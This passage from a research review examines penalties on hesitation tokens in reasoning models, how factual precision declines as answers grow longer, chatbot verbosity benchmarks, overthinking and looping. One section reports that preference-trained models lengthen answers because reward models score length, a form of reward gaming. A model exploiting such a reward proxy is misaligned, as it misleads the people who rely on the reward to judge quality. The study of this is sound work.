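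Their thought-switching penalty subtracts a fixed amount, α, from the logits of words such as "alternatively" during the first β tokens of each approach:

logit of a switching word = z − α for the first β tokens, then z

Because the penalty is time-limited, the model can still change course when an approach has made no progress. Wang and colleagues tested different penalty strengths (α) and durations (β) with QwQ-32B-Preview on competition problems from 2022 and 2023. With α between 3 and 20 and β between 300 and 700, accuracy varied from 35.2% to 39.8% without a steady trend. They chose the best combination, α = 3 and β = 600. A penalty of 3 cuts a word's odds to about a twentieth.

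The table shows the results on 30 competition problems from 2024, with 32 answers to each.

| Model | Accuracy | Switching words per answer | Average tokens between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 38.3% → 44.1% | 16.1 → 13.9 | 460 → 516 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 61.4% → 64.1% | 8.2 → 4.5 | 820 → 1,018 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.8% → 74.8% | 13.8 → 5.7 | 580 → 942 |

Prompting DeepSeek-R1 to complete every idea had much less effect. It reduced switching words only to 12.0 per answer, and accuracy fell to 72.4%.

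Wang and colleagues don't report the total length of the answers. Multiplying the last two columns suggests that it fell from about 8,000 to 5,400 tokens for DeepSeek-R1, but by only 3% for QwQ-32B-Preview. This estimate leaves out the text after the last switch, which may have grown as the model followed one approach further.

### Banning words of hesitation

*Don't Overthink It*, a survey of efficient reasoning by Yue, Du and colleagues (2025), describes a stricter method called NoWait. NoWait gives words that trigger unnecessary reflection a large negative logit throughout the text, which effectively bans them.

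Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?*, tested a similar ban on a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. They blocked eight expressions: "wait", "hmm", "hold on", "okay", "alternatively", "maybe", "but" and "however". Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, the length of an answer fell by 32%, from 5,845 tokens to 3,954, and accuracy fell from 41.5% to 40.9%. (The published averages differ slightly because they don't match the six individual results.)

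The test conditions favoured the ban. Answers could not exceed 8,192 tokens, and a model still reasoning at that limit got no credit. The original model averaged 7,410 tokens on one set of competition problems, so it must often have reached the limit.

The types of error changed more than the number. On the MATH500 benchmark, excessive reflection and truncation accounted for 86% of failures before the ban and 37% after it. Accuracy fell slightly, from 79.2% to 77.7%, so other errors must have become more common. If the percentages are shares of all wrong answers, they rose from about 3% of questions to 14%. With the ban, the model seems to have finished many answers it would otherwise have left unfinished, but got them wrong.

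Ding and colleagues also inserted a single "wait" into each of 100 answers that had none. Over the next 20 positions, the probability of another "wait" rose about 100-fold. Preventing one "wait" can therefore prevent several more, which is one reason blocking a single word can shorten an answer a lot.

### Fifty markers and a random control

The most thorough of these experiments concerns quantized models, which have their weights rounded to fewer bits to save memory. Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues (2026) found in *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* that heavy rounding often makes models reason for longer and less accurately. In the worst case, rounding a small model's weights to 3 bits raised its average reasoning length on MATH-500 from 5,200 tokens to 23,400 and lowered its accuracy from 85.6% to 47.0%. In 52% of its wrong answers, the rounded model had found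 the correct result and then abandoned it.

The remedy was to subtract between 0.5 and 4 from the logits of 50 markers of hesitation, such as "wait", "perhaps" and "mistake". This shortened the same small model's reasoning by an average of 12% to 23% across six quantized versions and five benchmarks, depending on the strength of the penalty. Accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly.

The 3-bit version improved most. With the best penalty, its reasoning on MATH-500 fell to 12,900 tokens and its accuracy rose to 61.2%. The number of correct answers it found and then abandoned fell from 139 to 58, while all other errors rose only from 126 to 136. Unlike in Ding and colleagues' test, most of the rescued answers were correct.

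Lotfi and colleagues also tested four larger models, which generally showed smaller reductions. Without quantization, reasoning became 5.6% to 10% shorter across the five models. For each version of a model, they tried eight penalty strengths on the same questions and reported the result for the most accurate one. Many of the accuracy gains are only one to three points, so they may be partly luck. The small model's averages at each strength avoid this problem.

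They then applied the same penalty to three other lists of 50 tokens in the small model.

| Penalised tokens | Reasoning length | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Markers of hesitation | 12% to 23% shorter | Same or slightly higher |
| Random tokens | Almost unchanged | Almost unchanged |
| Tokens most affected by rounding | Shorter with weak penalties | Lower with strong penalties |
| Tokens least affected by rounding | Up to 41% longer | Up to 9.5 points lower |

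The random list is a weaker control than it appears because it includes words such as "goalie", "preseason" and "Emoji", which a model solving a mathematics problem would almost never write even without a penalty. A stricter test would use words that are as common as the markers but don't suggest doubt.

When Lotfi and colleagues raised the markers' logits instead of lowering them, reasoning became up to 445% longer and accuracy fell by up to 34 points. This is stronger evidence that the markers influence length, since it shows the effect works in both directions.

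The penalty may also have missed many hesitations. All 50 penalized tokens begin with a space, but a word at the start of a paragraph normally has no space before it, which makes it a different token. Reasoning models are especially likely to write "Wait" right after a paragraph break, as the earlier figures showed. Penalizing both forms of each word might shorten the text further.

### Why some lists shorten text and others lengthen it

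Markers of hesitation have a large effect because they are likely at the points where the model might otherwise finish. Lotfi and colleagues found that these markers were two to four times as likely to be among the 20 most probable tokens when the model was uncertain about the next token.

Suppose a model has just finished an attempt at a problem. It ends its reasoning with probability 20%, opens a new branch with a marker such as "Wait" with probability 60%, and continues in some other way with probability 20%. Unless it ends its reasoning, it makes another attempt, after which the same probabilities apply. The table shows the effect of subtracting 1 from different logits.

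| Penalised tokens | Chance of ending after each attempt | Expected attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 5.0 |
| Branch-opening words | 32% | 3.1 |
| Token that ends the reasoning | 8% | 11.9 |
| Both | 15% | 6.7 |

Penalizing words that start a new line of reasoning reduces the number of attempts the model makes. If the penalty also covers the token that ends the reasoning, the text gets longer, even though words that signal hesitation are still penalized.

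This may explain the 41% increase in the quantized model. The tokens least affected by rounding include the marker that ends the reasoning and the stop token that ends the whole output, but Lotfi and colleagues did not penalise these two separately. The least affected tokens also include digits, mathematical symbols and the words "Final", "Answer" and "boxed", which often introduce a result. Penalising those could also delay an answer or spoil a calculation.

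Raising the logits of the whole list didn't shorten the reasoning either, which became about 10% longer even at the strongest setting. This is evidence that the two stop tokens weren't the only cause, although the digits and symbols got the same boost and would have competed with them. The experiments in which researchers blocked captioning models' stop token are cleaner evidence that suppressing the stop token lengthens text.

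### Penalising the same words in training

Applying a penalty while the model is writing isolates the penalty's effect better than training with it does. The weights and prompts stay the same, and researchers know exactly which logits they have changed. They can also vary the penalty's strength or reverse its sign, as Lotfi and colleagues did. Training runs often also reward correct answers, which makes the penalty's effect harder to separate.

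These penalties don't change the model's weights, so the experiments can't show the squeezing effect described earlier or any other result of training. None of them reports the stopping probability. The tests on hesitation also use questions with a definite answer, where much of the extra text is repeated checking, so they provide little evidence about whether longer answers move into subjects the model has learned poorly.

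Ding and colleagues make a rare comparison of the two approaches, using the same model and the same words. In their training method, DuP-PO, the model writes half of its practice answers under the ban and half without it. Training then doubles the reinforcement for successful answers written under the ban. In unsuccessful answers written without the ban, it doubles the penalty only on hesitation words. The table gives averages over the six benchmarks.

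| Version | Length in tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5,845 | 41.5% |
| Words banned during writing | 3,954 | 40.9% |
| Ordinary GRPO training | 5,488 | 43.7% |
| DuP-PO training | 4,911 | 44.7% |

After DuP-PO training, answers were 16% shorter even though the software no longer banned any words, so a trained model can keep part of the reduction. The penalty on individual words doesn't explain the whole 16%. Ordinary GRPO shortened answers by 6% without that penalty, and DuP-PO also gave extra reinforcement to whole answers written under the ban, including the tokens that ended them.

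## Measurements of accuracy as answers grow longer

Longer answers on the same subject usually contain a larger share of false claims, which supports the third link. The decline in accuracy is small for a strong model writing about well-documented subjects and larger for weaker models and obscure subjects. Researchers asked models for longer answers or compared early claims with later ones. None of the studies tested a penalty on particular words, so they don't establish how accurate the text added by such a penalty would be.

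### Asking GPT-4o for more words

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) made the most direct measurement in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*. They asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, for biographies of 183 people and descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus. Within each task, they changed only the requested length, from about 100 words to about 500. A checking program split each answer into short claims and compared them with Wikipedia, then searched Google for any that Wikipedia didn't support. Its verdicts matched those of human checkers on 89% of 786 claims.

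Factual precision is the share of an answer's checkable claims that the sources support. In the biographies, it fell from about 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. For the other subjects, it fell only from 98.1% to 96.9%.

Most of the decline in precision seems to happen near the start. If the number of claims grows in proportion to the number of words, the text beyond the first 100 words is about 90% accurate, whether the biography has 200 words or 500. In another of Zhao and colleagues' experiments, precision was 97.1% in the first sentence, 92.0% in the second and 90.8% over all sentences after the first. A biography usually opens with a person's nationality and profession, which are easy to get right, and then moves on to details that the model is more likely to get wrong. On these figures, lengthening a biography from 300 words to 400 would lower its precision by only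 about half a percentage point.

Asking for 500 words also differs from making the stop token less likely, because GPT-4o had the target length in its prompt and could fit its material to that length. A model that continues past its usual stopping point may have little left to add. The captioning models trained against their stop token also added less accurate material, but they were describing images, not recalling facts.

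### Whether one error leads to another

Zhao and colleagues tested three explanations for the decline. Under error propagation, a false claim causes more false claims later. Under the long-context explanation, the model becomes less accurate because it has more text to take into account. Under facts exhaustion, the model produces the facts it learned best first and has only less certain claims left.

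If one false claim leads to others, a penalty that prevents the first also makes later ones less likely. But if the model has run out of reliable facts, it may only replace that claim with another false one, and ending the answer would help more.

To look for propagation, Zhao and colleagues gave each supported claim a value x of 0 and each unsupported claim a value of 1. They then calculated the correlation between neighbouring claims in each answer:

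r = sum of (x_t − m)(x_(t+1) − m) / sum of (x_t − m)²

Here m is the share of unsupported claims in that answer. The average correlation was about 0.1 for neighbouring claims and close to zero for claims further apart. Results were similar for two other models, about 0.1 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 0.18 for Llama-3.1-8B. Even this weak correlation may not mean that one error leads to another, because the checking program often splits one sentence into several claims that share a mistake.

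They also made the first sentence of each biography less accurate, for example by changing Harrison Ford's date of birth, and had GPT-4o continue from there. Precision fell from 97.1% to 83.0% in the first sentence and from 92.0% to 91.5% in the second. Over all later sentences, it rose from 90.8% to 91.2%. This is good evidence that a small false detail has little effect on the accuracy of the rest of a biography. A wrong profession might do more damage than a wrong birth date, which has few consequences for the rest of a life story.

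A later experiment seems to contradict these results. Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, tested 16 models with 1 billion to 12 billion parameters on 600 topics. Each prompt asked five factual questions about one topic. After three wrong answers in a row, accuracy on the next question fell from 45% to 24%, and after four right answers it rose from 30% to 57%. The researchers interpret this to mean that both wrong and right answers make more of the same likely.

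Differences between topics could produce the same pattern. Half of the topics came from Wikipedia's most viewed pages and half from its least viewed. Suppose a model answers 70% of questions correctly on familiar topics and 20% on obscure ones, and no answer affects any other. Its overall accuracy is 45%, but after three errors in a row the topic is almost certainly obscure, so the chance of a correct next answer is only about 23%. Zhao and colleagues' formula largely avoids this problem because it subtracts each answer's own error rate.

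Errors may spread more easily in a conversation. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, had a second language model ask follow-up questions based on the conversation so far. They found that false claims became more common in later turns and attribute this to earlier errors carrying over. A follow-up question can ask about a court case the model invented, whereas a model writing a single biography doesn't have to return to an invented detail. Follow-up questions may also ask for more obscure information, so part of the rise could come from the model running out of relevant knowledge.

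### Long context and exhausted knowledge

Zhao and colleagues tested the effect of long context by asking GPT-4o for biographies in two sections. The first covered the person's early life or personal life and varied from 100 to 500 words. The second always covered the person's career in about 200 words, and they scored only this section. Its precision stayed near 92.5% however long the first section was, so the amount of preceding text doesn't explain the decline at these lengths.

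To test for facts exhaustion, the researchers compared 400-word answers on one topic with 400-word answers that gave 200 words to each of two topics. They combined the single-topic answers in pairs, so that both versions covered the same topics in equal amounts.

| Topics | One topic per answer | Two topics per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Early life and career | 86.02% | 88.27% |
| Early life and personal life | 82.49% | 85.35% |

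Every answer had the same requested length, so total length can't explain the gap. The results support the narrower conclusion that GPT-4o's precision falls when it has to write more about one topic, as facts exhaustion predicts.

Zhao and colleagues didn't measure what the model knew about each person, so the experiment doesn't show that it had run out of knowledge. Some of the unsupported claims may be true. The checking program counts a claim as an error if it finds no support, and details of a minor actor's childhood are harder to find online than a birthplace. The prompt also required 400 words on topics where the model might otherwise have stopped much sooner.

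The choice of topic seems to matter more than how much the model writes about it. Career sections were about 92.5% accurate in the long-context test. If they were equally accurate here, the early-life sections in the two-topic answers must have been only about 84% accurate. That eight- or nine-point gap is much larger than the two or three points lost by staying on one topic. The effect of a penalty that delays stopping would therefore depend on what the model writes about next. Extra text on a painter's best-known works, for example, might be more reliable than extra text on the painter's childhood.

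Fiction is a useful comparison because a model that invents its facts can't run out of them. *Lost in Stories*, a 2026 study of long stories written by several models, found that the number of contradictions per page stays about the same as stories get longer. The study counts contradictions within a story, not false claims about the world, but its results also give little sign that errors become more frequent as a text gets longer.

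### Biographies that begin well and drift

Earlier work looked at the order of true and false claims within an answer. Spataru, Hambro and colleagues (2024), in *Know When To Stop*, had Llama 2 70B write 500 biographies and calculated a drift score for each one:

drift score = (share of claims before the cut that are true + share after the cut that are false) / 2

The program tries every possible cut and keeps the highest score. If a biography starts with four true claims, followed by one true and five false claims in any order, the best cut gives a score of at least 0.92. The average score was 0.78. Choosing the best cut inflates the score even when the order is random, so the researchers also shuffled the claims. In more than 40% of the biographies, true claims came before false ones much more consistently than chance would explain.

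The drift often began early. In 37% of biographies, the cut that best separated true claims from false ones fell within the first tenth of the claims, and fewer than 7% had ten correct claims before the first error. Spataru and colleagues found no correlation between a biography's length and its drift score, so long biographies were no more likely than short ones to switch cleanly from true to false, although the text after the switch was still unreliable.

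They then tried several ways to end the biographies sooner. The numbers of true and false claims in this table are calculated from the published averages.

| When the biography ends | True claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|
| No early stopping | 19.6 | 24.3 |
| Stop token is among the five most likely tokens | 8.4 | 6.1 |
| Stop token is among the ten most likely tokens | 3.8 | 1.6 |
| Sentences agree much less with other sampled biographies | 9.1 | 4.3 |
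| Best cut, chosen with the true and false claims known | 8.2 | 1.8 |

The best cut removed 92% of the false claims but also 58% of the true ones. No practical system could use this cut, because it requires knowing in advance which claims are false. Ending the answer when the stop token became one of the five most likely next tokens kept about as many true claims but over three times as many false ones.

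The stop token's rank may therefore carry some information about where the reliable part of an answer ends, and a penalty that lowers the rank could weaken that signal. But early claims were more reliable in general, so cutting every biography after about 14 claims, which the comparison didn't test, might have worked just as well.

### From correct facts to inventions and repetition

In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) deliberately asked models for more answers than the models knew. They wrote 95 questions, each with at most 15 answers, and asked for up to 25 answers to each. For example, they asked for 25 colours in the Olympic rings, which have only five. The models came from the Pythia, OLMo, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, all now old.

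The models usually gave correct answers first, then invented some, and finally repeated themselves. In every combination of model and question set, this order was far more consistent than chance would produce. The definitions explain part of it, since an answer can count as a repetition only after it has appeared, but they don't explain why correct answers came before invented ones.

The models also gave false answers when the prompt didn't specify 25 answers. Without that number, larger Pythia models produced fewer repetitions per list than smaller ones (9.7 compared with 16.4) but more false answers (6.2 compared with 2.9). Telling models to stop when they couldn't recall more facts didn't reliably help. Llama 2 and Llama 3 base models often moved on to another list when the prompt included examples of doing so, but nearly all the models trained to follow instructions gave more false answers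 when told to give only facts they were sure of.

The experiment most relevant to penalties changed the temperature, a number that divides every logit before the softmax. A higher temperature spreads probability more evenly, so the model picks unlikely tokens more often. Raising it made Pythia-12B repeat itself less, but the model also gave more invented answers and fewer correct ones. Other models showed the same pattern.

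A repetition penalty might similarly lead a model to invent answers instead of repeating them. Ivgi and colleagues left repetition penalties to future work, so their study suggests the third link for these penalties but doesn't show it. The penalty can also make the stop token more likely, in which case the model may end the list instead of inventing another answer.

### Findings that seem to point the other way

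Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, found that invented objects cluster towards the end of an image description, whether it is short or long. They conclude that asking for shorter descriptions doesn't remove this pattern. Zhao and colleagues cite the study as evidence that longer descriptions don't lead to more hallucinations, which is a broader claim than the study makes.

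The published scores allow a rough comparison of short and long descriptions from four models. The table shows the share of invented objects, measured by CHAIR, which was used earlier for captions.

| Model | Short descriptions | Long descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 7.6% | 7.3% |
| LLaVA | 10.5% | 11.3% |
| LLaMA-Adapter | 8.4% | 13.7% |
| mPLUG-Owl | 7.1% | 16.5% |

The share of mentioned objects that were invented was about the same for short and long descriptions in two models, but much higher for long descriptions in the other two. Longer descriptions therefore don't always contain a larger share of errors. In all four models, long descriptions were more likely to contain at least one invented object, as one would expect since they mention more objects.

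Training can also make answers both longer and more accurate. In one example from *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025), training that rewarded factual accuracy made an answer from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct much longer and reduced its errors. A single example with this reward shows only that better training can outweigh the effect of length.

Comparisons between models are even harder to interpret, because stronger models may write more. In *Legal Research Bench* (2026), models that wrote longer answers to legal questions tended to score higher, with a rank correlation of about 0.7. However, GPT-5.5 had the second-highest score with one of the shortest average answers, about 990 words. *HalluScore* (2026) tested models on Arabic questions that tend to produce errors. OpenAI's o3 averaged 5 words per answer, and more than 80% of its answers were factually false. Claude Opus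 averaged 25 words and gave factually false answers 33% of the time, but it gave more partly false answers than o3, perhaps because it elaborated more.

*Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) describes an experiment in which one model answered 50 questions from the same documents, either concisely, normally or in detail. Concise answers agreed best with the documents. After the scores were adjusted for answer length, the order reversed, with 0.82 for detailed answers and 0.71 for concise ones. But the prompts differed only in the length they asked for, so adjusting for length can remove much of the effect the experiment was meant to measure. The reversal doesn't show that a reader would find fewer errors in the detailed answers.

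### Results from newer models

No known study has repeated the GPT-4o length experiment on a leading model from 2025 or 2026, so nobody knows whether the decline has become smaller. Fan and colleagues cite an error rate of about 1% for the GPT-5 family on LongFact, the collection from which Zhao and colleagues drew their 140 subjects. When GPT-4o wrote 500 words on those subjects, about 3% of its claims were unsupported. The two figures come from different tests, but both are low enough that precision can't fall very far during a typical answer on a familiar subject.

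Accuracy has much more room to decline on harder questions. On the *HalluHard* questions, which cover law, medicine, research and programming, Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, made false or unsupported claims at a rate of about 60% without web search and about 30% with it. These figures show that newer models still reach the limits of their knowledge, but they don't show how accuracy changes within an answer.

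Obaid ul Islam and colleagues ran the closest later test of position within an answer. Accuracy fell from 51.3% on the first of the five questions to 30.1% on the fifth, a much steeper drop than GPT-4o's. The two declines aren't directly comparable, because the prompt fixed the order of the questions and the models were much smaller. Under facts exhaustion, a model states its most reliable facts first, which these models couldn't do. Later questions may also have been harder, since another language model wrote them from a Wikipedia article and might have started with the main facts. The analysis by position covers only the combined answers, so it doesn't separate the effect of position from that of question difficulty.

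Most models did somewhat better when asked each question separately, which suggests that the longer format itself caused some errors. But the models got more questions wrong in both formats than right in both, so missing knowledge was a common cause of error even in one-sentence answers.

Models also differ in how well they handle a shortage of information. *From Generation to Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment in which models rewrote doctors' messages to make them more empathetic. When the original was shorter than 200 characters, the rewritten message contained 1.45 to 1.9 times as many facts. When the original was longer than 600 characters, the number of facts stayed about the same.

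For most of the models, precision was 12 to 23 percentage points lower on short messages than on long ones. Mistral's precision was 88% on long messages and 65% on short ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash also added facts to short messages, but its precision stayed between 90% and 95%. The text that models add to the same short message can therefore be much less accurate in some models than in others.

### When a less precise answer is more useful

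A longer answer can have lower average precision without being worse. Suppose GPT-4o makes 15 claims per 100 words. At the precision Zhao and colleagues measured, a 100-word biography would contain about 14 true claims and 1 false one, and a 500-word biography about 68 true claims and 7 false ones. A reader who wants a full account of someone's life may prefer the longer version, but someone who will copy every statement into an official record may not.

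Under the earlier scoring rule, a true claim earns 1 point and a false one loses λ points, so GPT-4o's extra text raises the score as long as λ is below about 8.5. In the Llama 2 70B biographies that Spataru and colleagues studied, only about a third of the claims after the best cutoff point were true, so that text raises the score only if λ is below about 0.5. Longer answers would therefore be reasonable for many uses of GPT-4o but a poor choice for almost any factual use of Llama 2 70B.

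This calculation counts all true claims equally, though some are more useful than others. In *Legal Research Bench*, most models wrote much more than the experts, whose answers averaged 536 words. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged about 2,320. Much of the extra text was headings, background and undisputed points, so it was often neither false nor helpful.

A longer answer also does not necessarily cover more of what a reader needs. *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?* (2026) compared models that answer questions from a set of sources. Qwen2.5-72B wrote the longest answers in its family but covered no more of the reference information than the 7-billion-parameter version. Two Qwen models both wrote answers of about 93 words with similar numbers of facts, yet the newer one's coverage was 19 percentage points lower. Some of this gap may come from looser paraphrasing that the scoring program failed to match.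 Length mattered more in a comparison of two Llama models, where the newer one wrote answers about half as long and its coverage was 8.9 points lower. The shorter length explained most of that drop.

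## Observed verbosity and failure to stop in released models

Some released models keep writing after they have answered the request, though they may add only a few sentences. Others write until a length limit cuts them off and may never reach a result. Researchers have produced both failures in experiments without penalising particular words.

### Longer answers from preference training

In a common form of preference training, a reward model learns to predict which answer people prefer, and reinforcement learning then trains the chat model to earn high scores from the reward model. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models this way in three settings: WebGPT, which has general questions with human preference labels; Stack, which has technical questions with answers ranked by upvotes; and RLCD, which has conversations in which a program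 prompted a model for good and bad replies.

They then replaced the reward model with a rule that considered only length:

reward = 1 − |length / target length − 1|

A simulated panel of human judges compared the trained models' answers with the starting model's, so a score of 50% means no improvement.

| Setting | Starting length in tokens | Length with reward model | Length with length-only reward | Preferred with reward model | Preferred with length-only reward |
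|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 230 | 118 | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 | 257 | 252 | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 | 94 | 98 | 63% | 64% |

The length-only reward reproduced nearly all of the improvement. The simulated judges' possible preference for long answers would explain only part of this result. On WebGPT, the longest of eight answers from the starting model averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of comparisons, while the model trained for length won 56% with shorter answers, so training for length must also have changed the content.

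Singhal and colleagues traced most of the growth in answer length to the reward models, whose scores rose with length. Among WebGPT answers of similar length, ordinary training raised the reward by only 2% of the total gain. They tried several remedies, including a stronger KL penalty and a deduction for length, but every run that raised the reward still produced longer answers than the starting model did.

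### Unnecessary text in chat answers

Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, measured how much models write when a very short answer is enough. Their benchmark, YapBench, has 304 prompts, each with a minimal sufficient answer. For "Who wrote 1984?", that answer is "George Orwell". The excess is

excess = the larger of 0 and (answer length − minimal length), in characters

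The prompts include 126 factual questions, 118 requests for one line of code and 60 unclear inputs, such as "..." or "42". Borisov and colleagues took the median excess in each category and averaged the three medians. They tested 76 models and counted only the visible answer, not any separate reasoning. The table shows seven of the models.

| Model | Unclear input | Factual question | One line of code | Average |
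|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18 | 36 | 14 | 23 |
| GLM-4.7 | 139 | 59 | 2 | 66 |
| GPT-5.2 | 190 | 50 | 21 | 87 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 218 | 51 | 23 | 97 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 335 | 87 | 257 | 226 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 235 | 303 | 741 | 426 |
| GLM-4.5 | 1,200 | 986 | 2,096 | 1,427 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model in the table, had the lowest score of the 76 models. Newer models tended to write slightly more, but release date explained only about 4% of the variation. A developer's newer model can also be far briefer than its predecessor: GLM-4.5 had the highest score, while its successor GLM-4.7 had the fourth lowest.

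Reasoning before answering had no consistent effect on the visible text. It left Claude Opus 4.5's score almost unchanged, halved DeepSeek V3.2's, and tripled Qwen-Plus's.

Much of the extra text covers familiar facts. Asked for the largest planet, several models named Jupiter and then gave its diameter and mass. Extra text can still introduce errors. Asked for the smallest planet, Grok 4.1 Fast correctly named Mercury and gave its diameter as 4,879 km, but then added that Pluto, at 2,377 km, was larger. Both diameters were right, so missing knowledge doesn't explain the mistake. YapBench doesn't score accuracy, so it can't show how common such errors are.

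### Reasoning that continues too long

*OptimalThinkingBench* (2025) includes simple questions, such as the length of a one-metre rod in centimetres. Most of the reasoning models it tested used more than 1,300 reasoning tokens on these questions, though OpenAI's o3 averaged 235 and GPT-OSS-120B averaged 154.

To find out how much of the reasoning helps, Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, cut it off at many points and had the model answer 16 times from each. They tested six open-weight models, which anyone can download, on mathematics, science and programming questions. For each run of reasoning, they calculated

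share of late tokens = 1 − tokens up to the first accuracy peak / all reasoning tokens

loss of accuracy = peak accuracy − accuracy after all the reasoning

On average, 64.3% of tokens came after accuracy first peaked, and final accuracy was 9.03 percentage points below that peak. On MATH500, 78.8% of the reasoning came after the peak, but accuracy fell by only 1.83 points. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, 61.4% came after the peak and accuracy fell by 16.98 points.

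The loss of accuracy is probably smaller than these figures, because the highest of many noisy measurements is usually too high. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering correctly wherever its reasoning stops. With 16 answers at each of 32 points, roughly the number for an average run, the highest measured accuracy would average about 75%. This would look like a 25-point loss even though the extra reasoning did no harm. The distortion is largest for questions that a model gets right about half the time, which may be one reason the loss was larger on GPQA. Guan and colleagues also found that most later steps left accuracy unchanged.

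Du, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *OckBench*, compare total output, including reasoning, on 200 problems. The benchmark's current version covers models from 2026.

| Model and effort setting | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (medium) | 82.0% | 3,177 |
| GPT-5.5 (medium) | 86.0% | 4,692 |
| GPT-5.5 (extra high) | 90.0% | 13,271 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.0% | 7,481 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.5% | 28,582 |
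| DeepSeek V4 Flash (maximum) | 82.5% | 83,585 |

DeepSeek V4 Flash used 26 times as many tokens as GPT-5.4 for almost the same accuracy on a benchmark by Du and colleagues. The gap is probably smaller on ordinary problems, because they selected the problems on which models' response lengths differed most. They also ran DeepSeek at its maximum effort setting and GPT-5.4 at medium. The benchmark uses greedy decoding, which often causes reasoning models to loop, so some of the highest average token counts may include answers that never ended.

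*Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that average output length on benchmark questions was growing about 2.2-fold a year for ordinary models and fivefold for reasoning models. The drop in output length from Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.7 shows that individual developers can reverse this trend.

### Reasoning models that never finish

Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, tested open-weight models on problems from AIME, an American secondary-school mathematics contest. They collected 20 answers per problem, each limited to about 30,000 tokens, with no repetition penalty. They counted an answer as looping if the same sequence of 30 words or tokens appeared in it at least 20 times. The table shows the rates at temperature 0 (greedy search).

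| Model | Looping answers |
|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 54% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | 4% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 43% |

Larger models looped less than smaller ones in the same family. The OpenThinker3 models learned from QwQ-32B's answers but looped more than it did. Pipis and colleagues conclude that imperfect learning is a major cause, since a student model that copied its teacher perfectly would loop no more than the teacher. Newer small models still loop, and Liquid AI reports a rate of 22.9% for Qwen3.5-4B.

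Pipis and colleagues explain how a student model can learn to loop from a teacher model that rarely does. Suppose the teacher takes the correct next step 70% of the time and returns to an earlier point 30% of the time. A student that can't distinguish the correct step from four others splits the 70% among all five, giving each 14%. Returning is easy to learn and keeps its 30%, so it becomes the most likely choice, and greedy search picks it every time.

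A small model trained from scratch to find a path through a diagram with five branches showed the same behavior. With greedy decoding, it kept returning to the start and reached the goal only 5.5% of the time, although picking a branch at random would succeed 20% of the time. Its training did not penalize any tokens.

A model can also repeat a mistake when it scores several choices almost equally. In a second version of the diagram task, the model ranked the same choice first on 80% of consecutive visits to the branching point. Each repetition of a passage then raises the probability that the model assigns to the next copy.

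Raising the temperature largely removed the loops, but the smaller models still wrote more than the larger ones. In a version of the first diagram task that also taught the model to explore wrong branches, the model took about 67 steps at temperature 1, compared with 25 for a perfect learner. The same weakness can therefore make a model write endlessly at a low temperature and stop late at a higher one.

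Phi-4-reasoning had more trouble ending the answer itself. It often found and presented the solution, then kept repeating sentences such as "We'll produce answer in plain text." Unlike the other models, it looped more on easy problems, probably because it reached the solution more often on those. A version with some additional reinforcement learning looped at almost the same rate, 45%.

### Loops of meaning before loops of wording

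A model can repeat the same reasoning before it repeats the same words. Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Circular Reasoning* using LoopBench, a set of 700 tasks designed to provoke loops, such as logic puzzles and long calculations. They distinguish statement loops, which repeat sentences, from numerical loops, which repeat digits.

The table shows how often four models fell into statement loops. At higher temperatures, the software could also choose from more candidate tokens.

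| Model | Temperature 0.1 | Temperature 0.6 | Temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.4% | 44.9% | 3.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 45.4% | 36.0% | 2.2% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 33.4% | 13.4% | 9.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.6% | 4.3% | 0.9% |

Statement loops were much rarer, at 0% to 4.9%, in the models that Duan and colleagues ran through developers' own services with default settings. The rate was 0.3% for both Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 with reasoning turned on.

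Numerical loops were more common in many models, but the test may overcount them. It counts any repeated sequence of digits longer than 500 tokens as a loop. One task asks for 700 decimal places of the square root of 99,980,001. The root is exactly 9,999, so a correct answer would have 700 zeros after the decimal point and could be counted as a loop.

To study how a model repeats the same ideas in different words, Duan and colleagues grouped its sentences by its internal activations. The model was already cycling through the same few groups before its wording repeated, with sentences such as "Wait, let me think differently" and "Wait, maybe I misread the problem". Words such as "Wait" and "But" became unusually frequent just before the repetition began.

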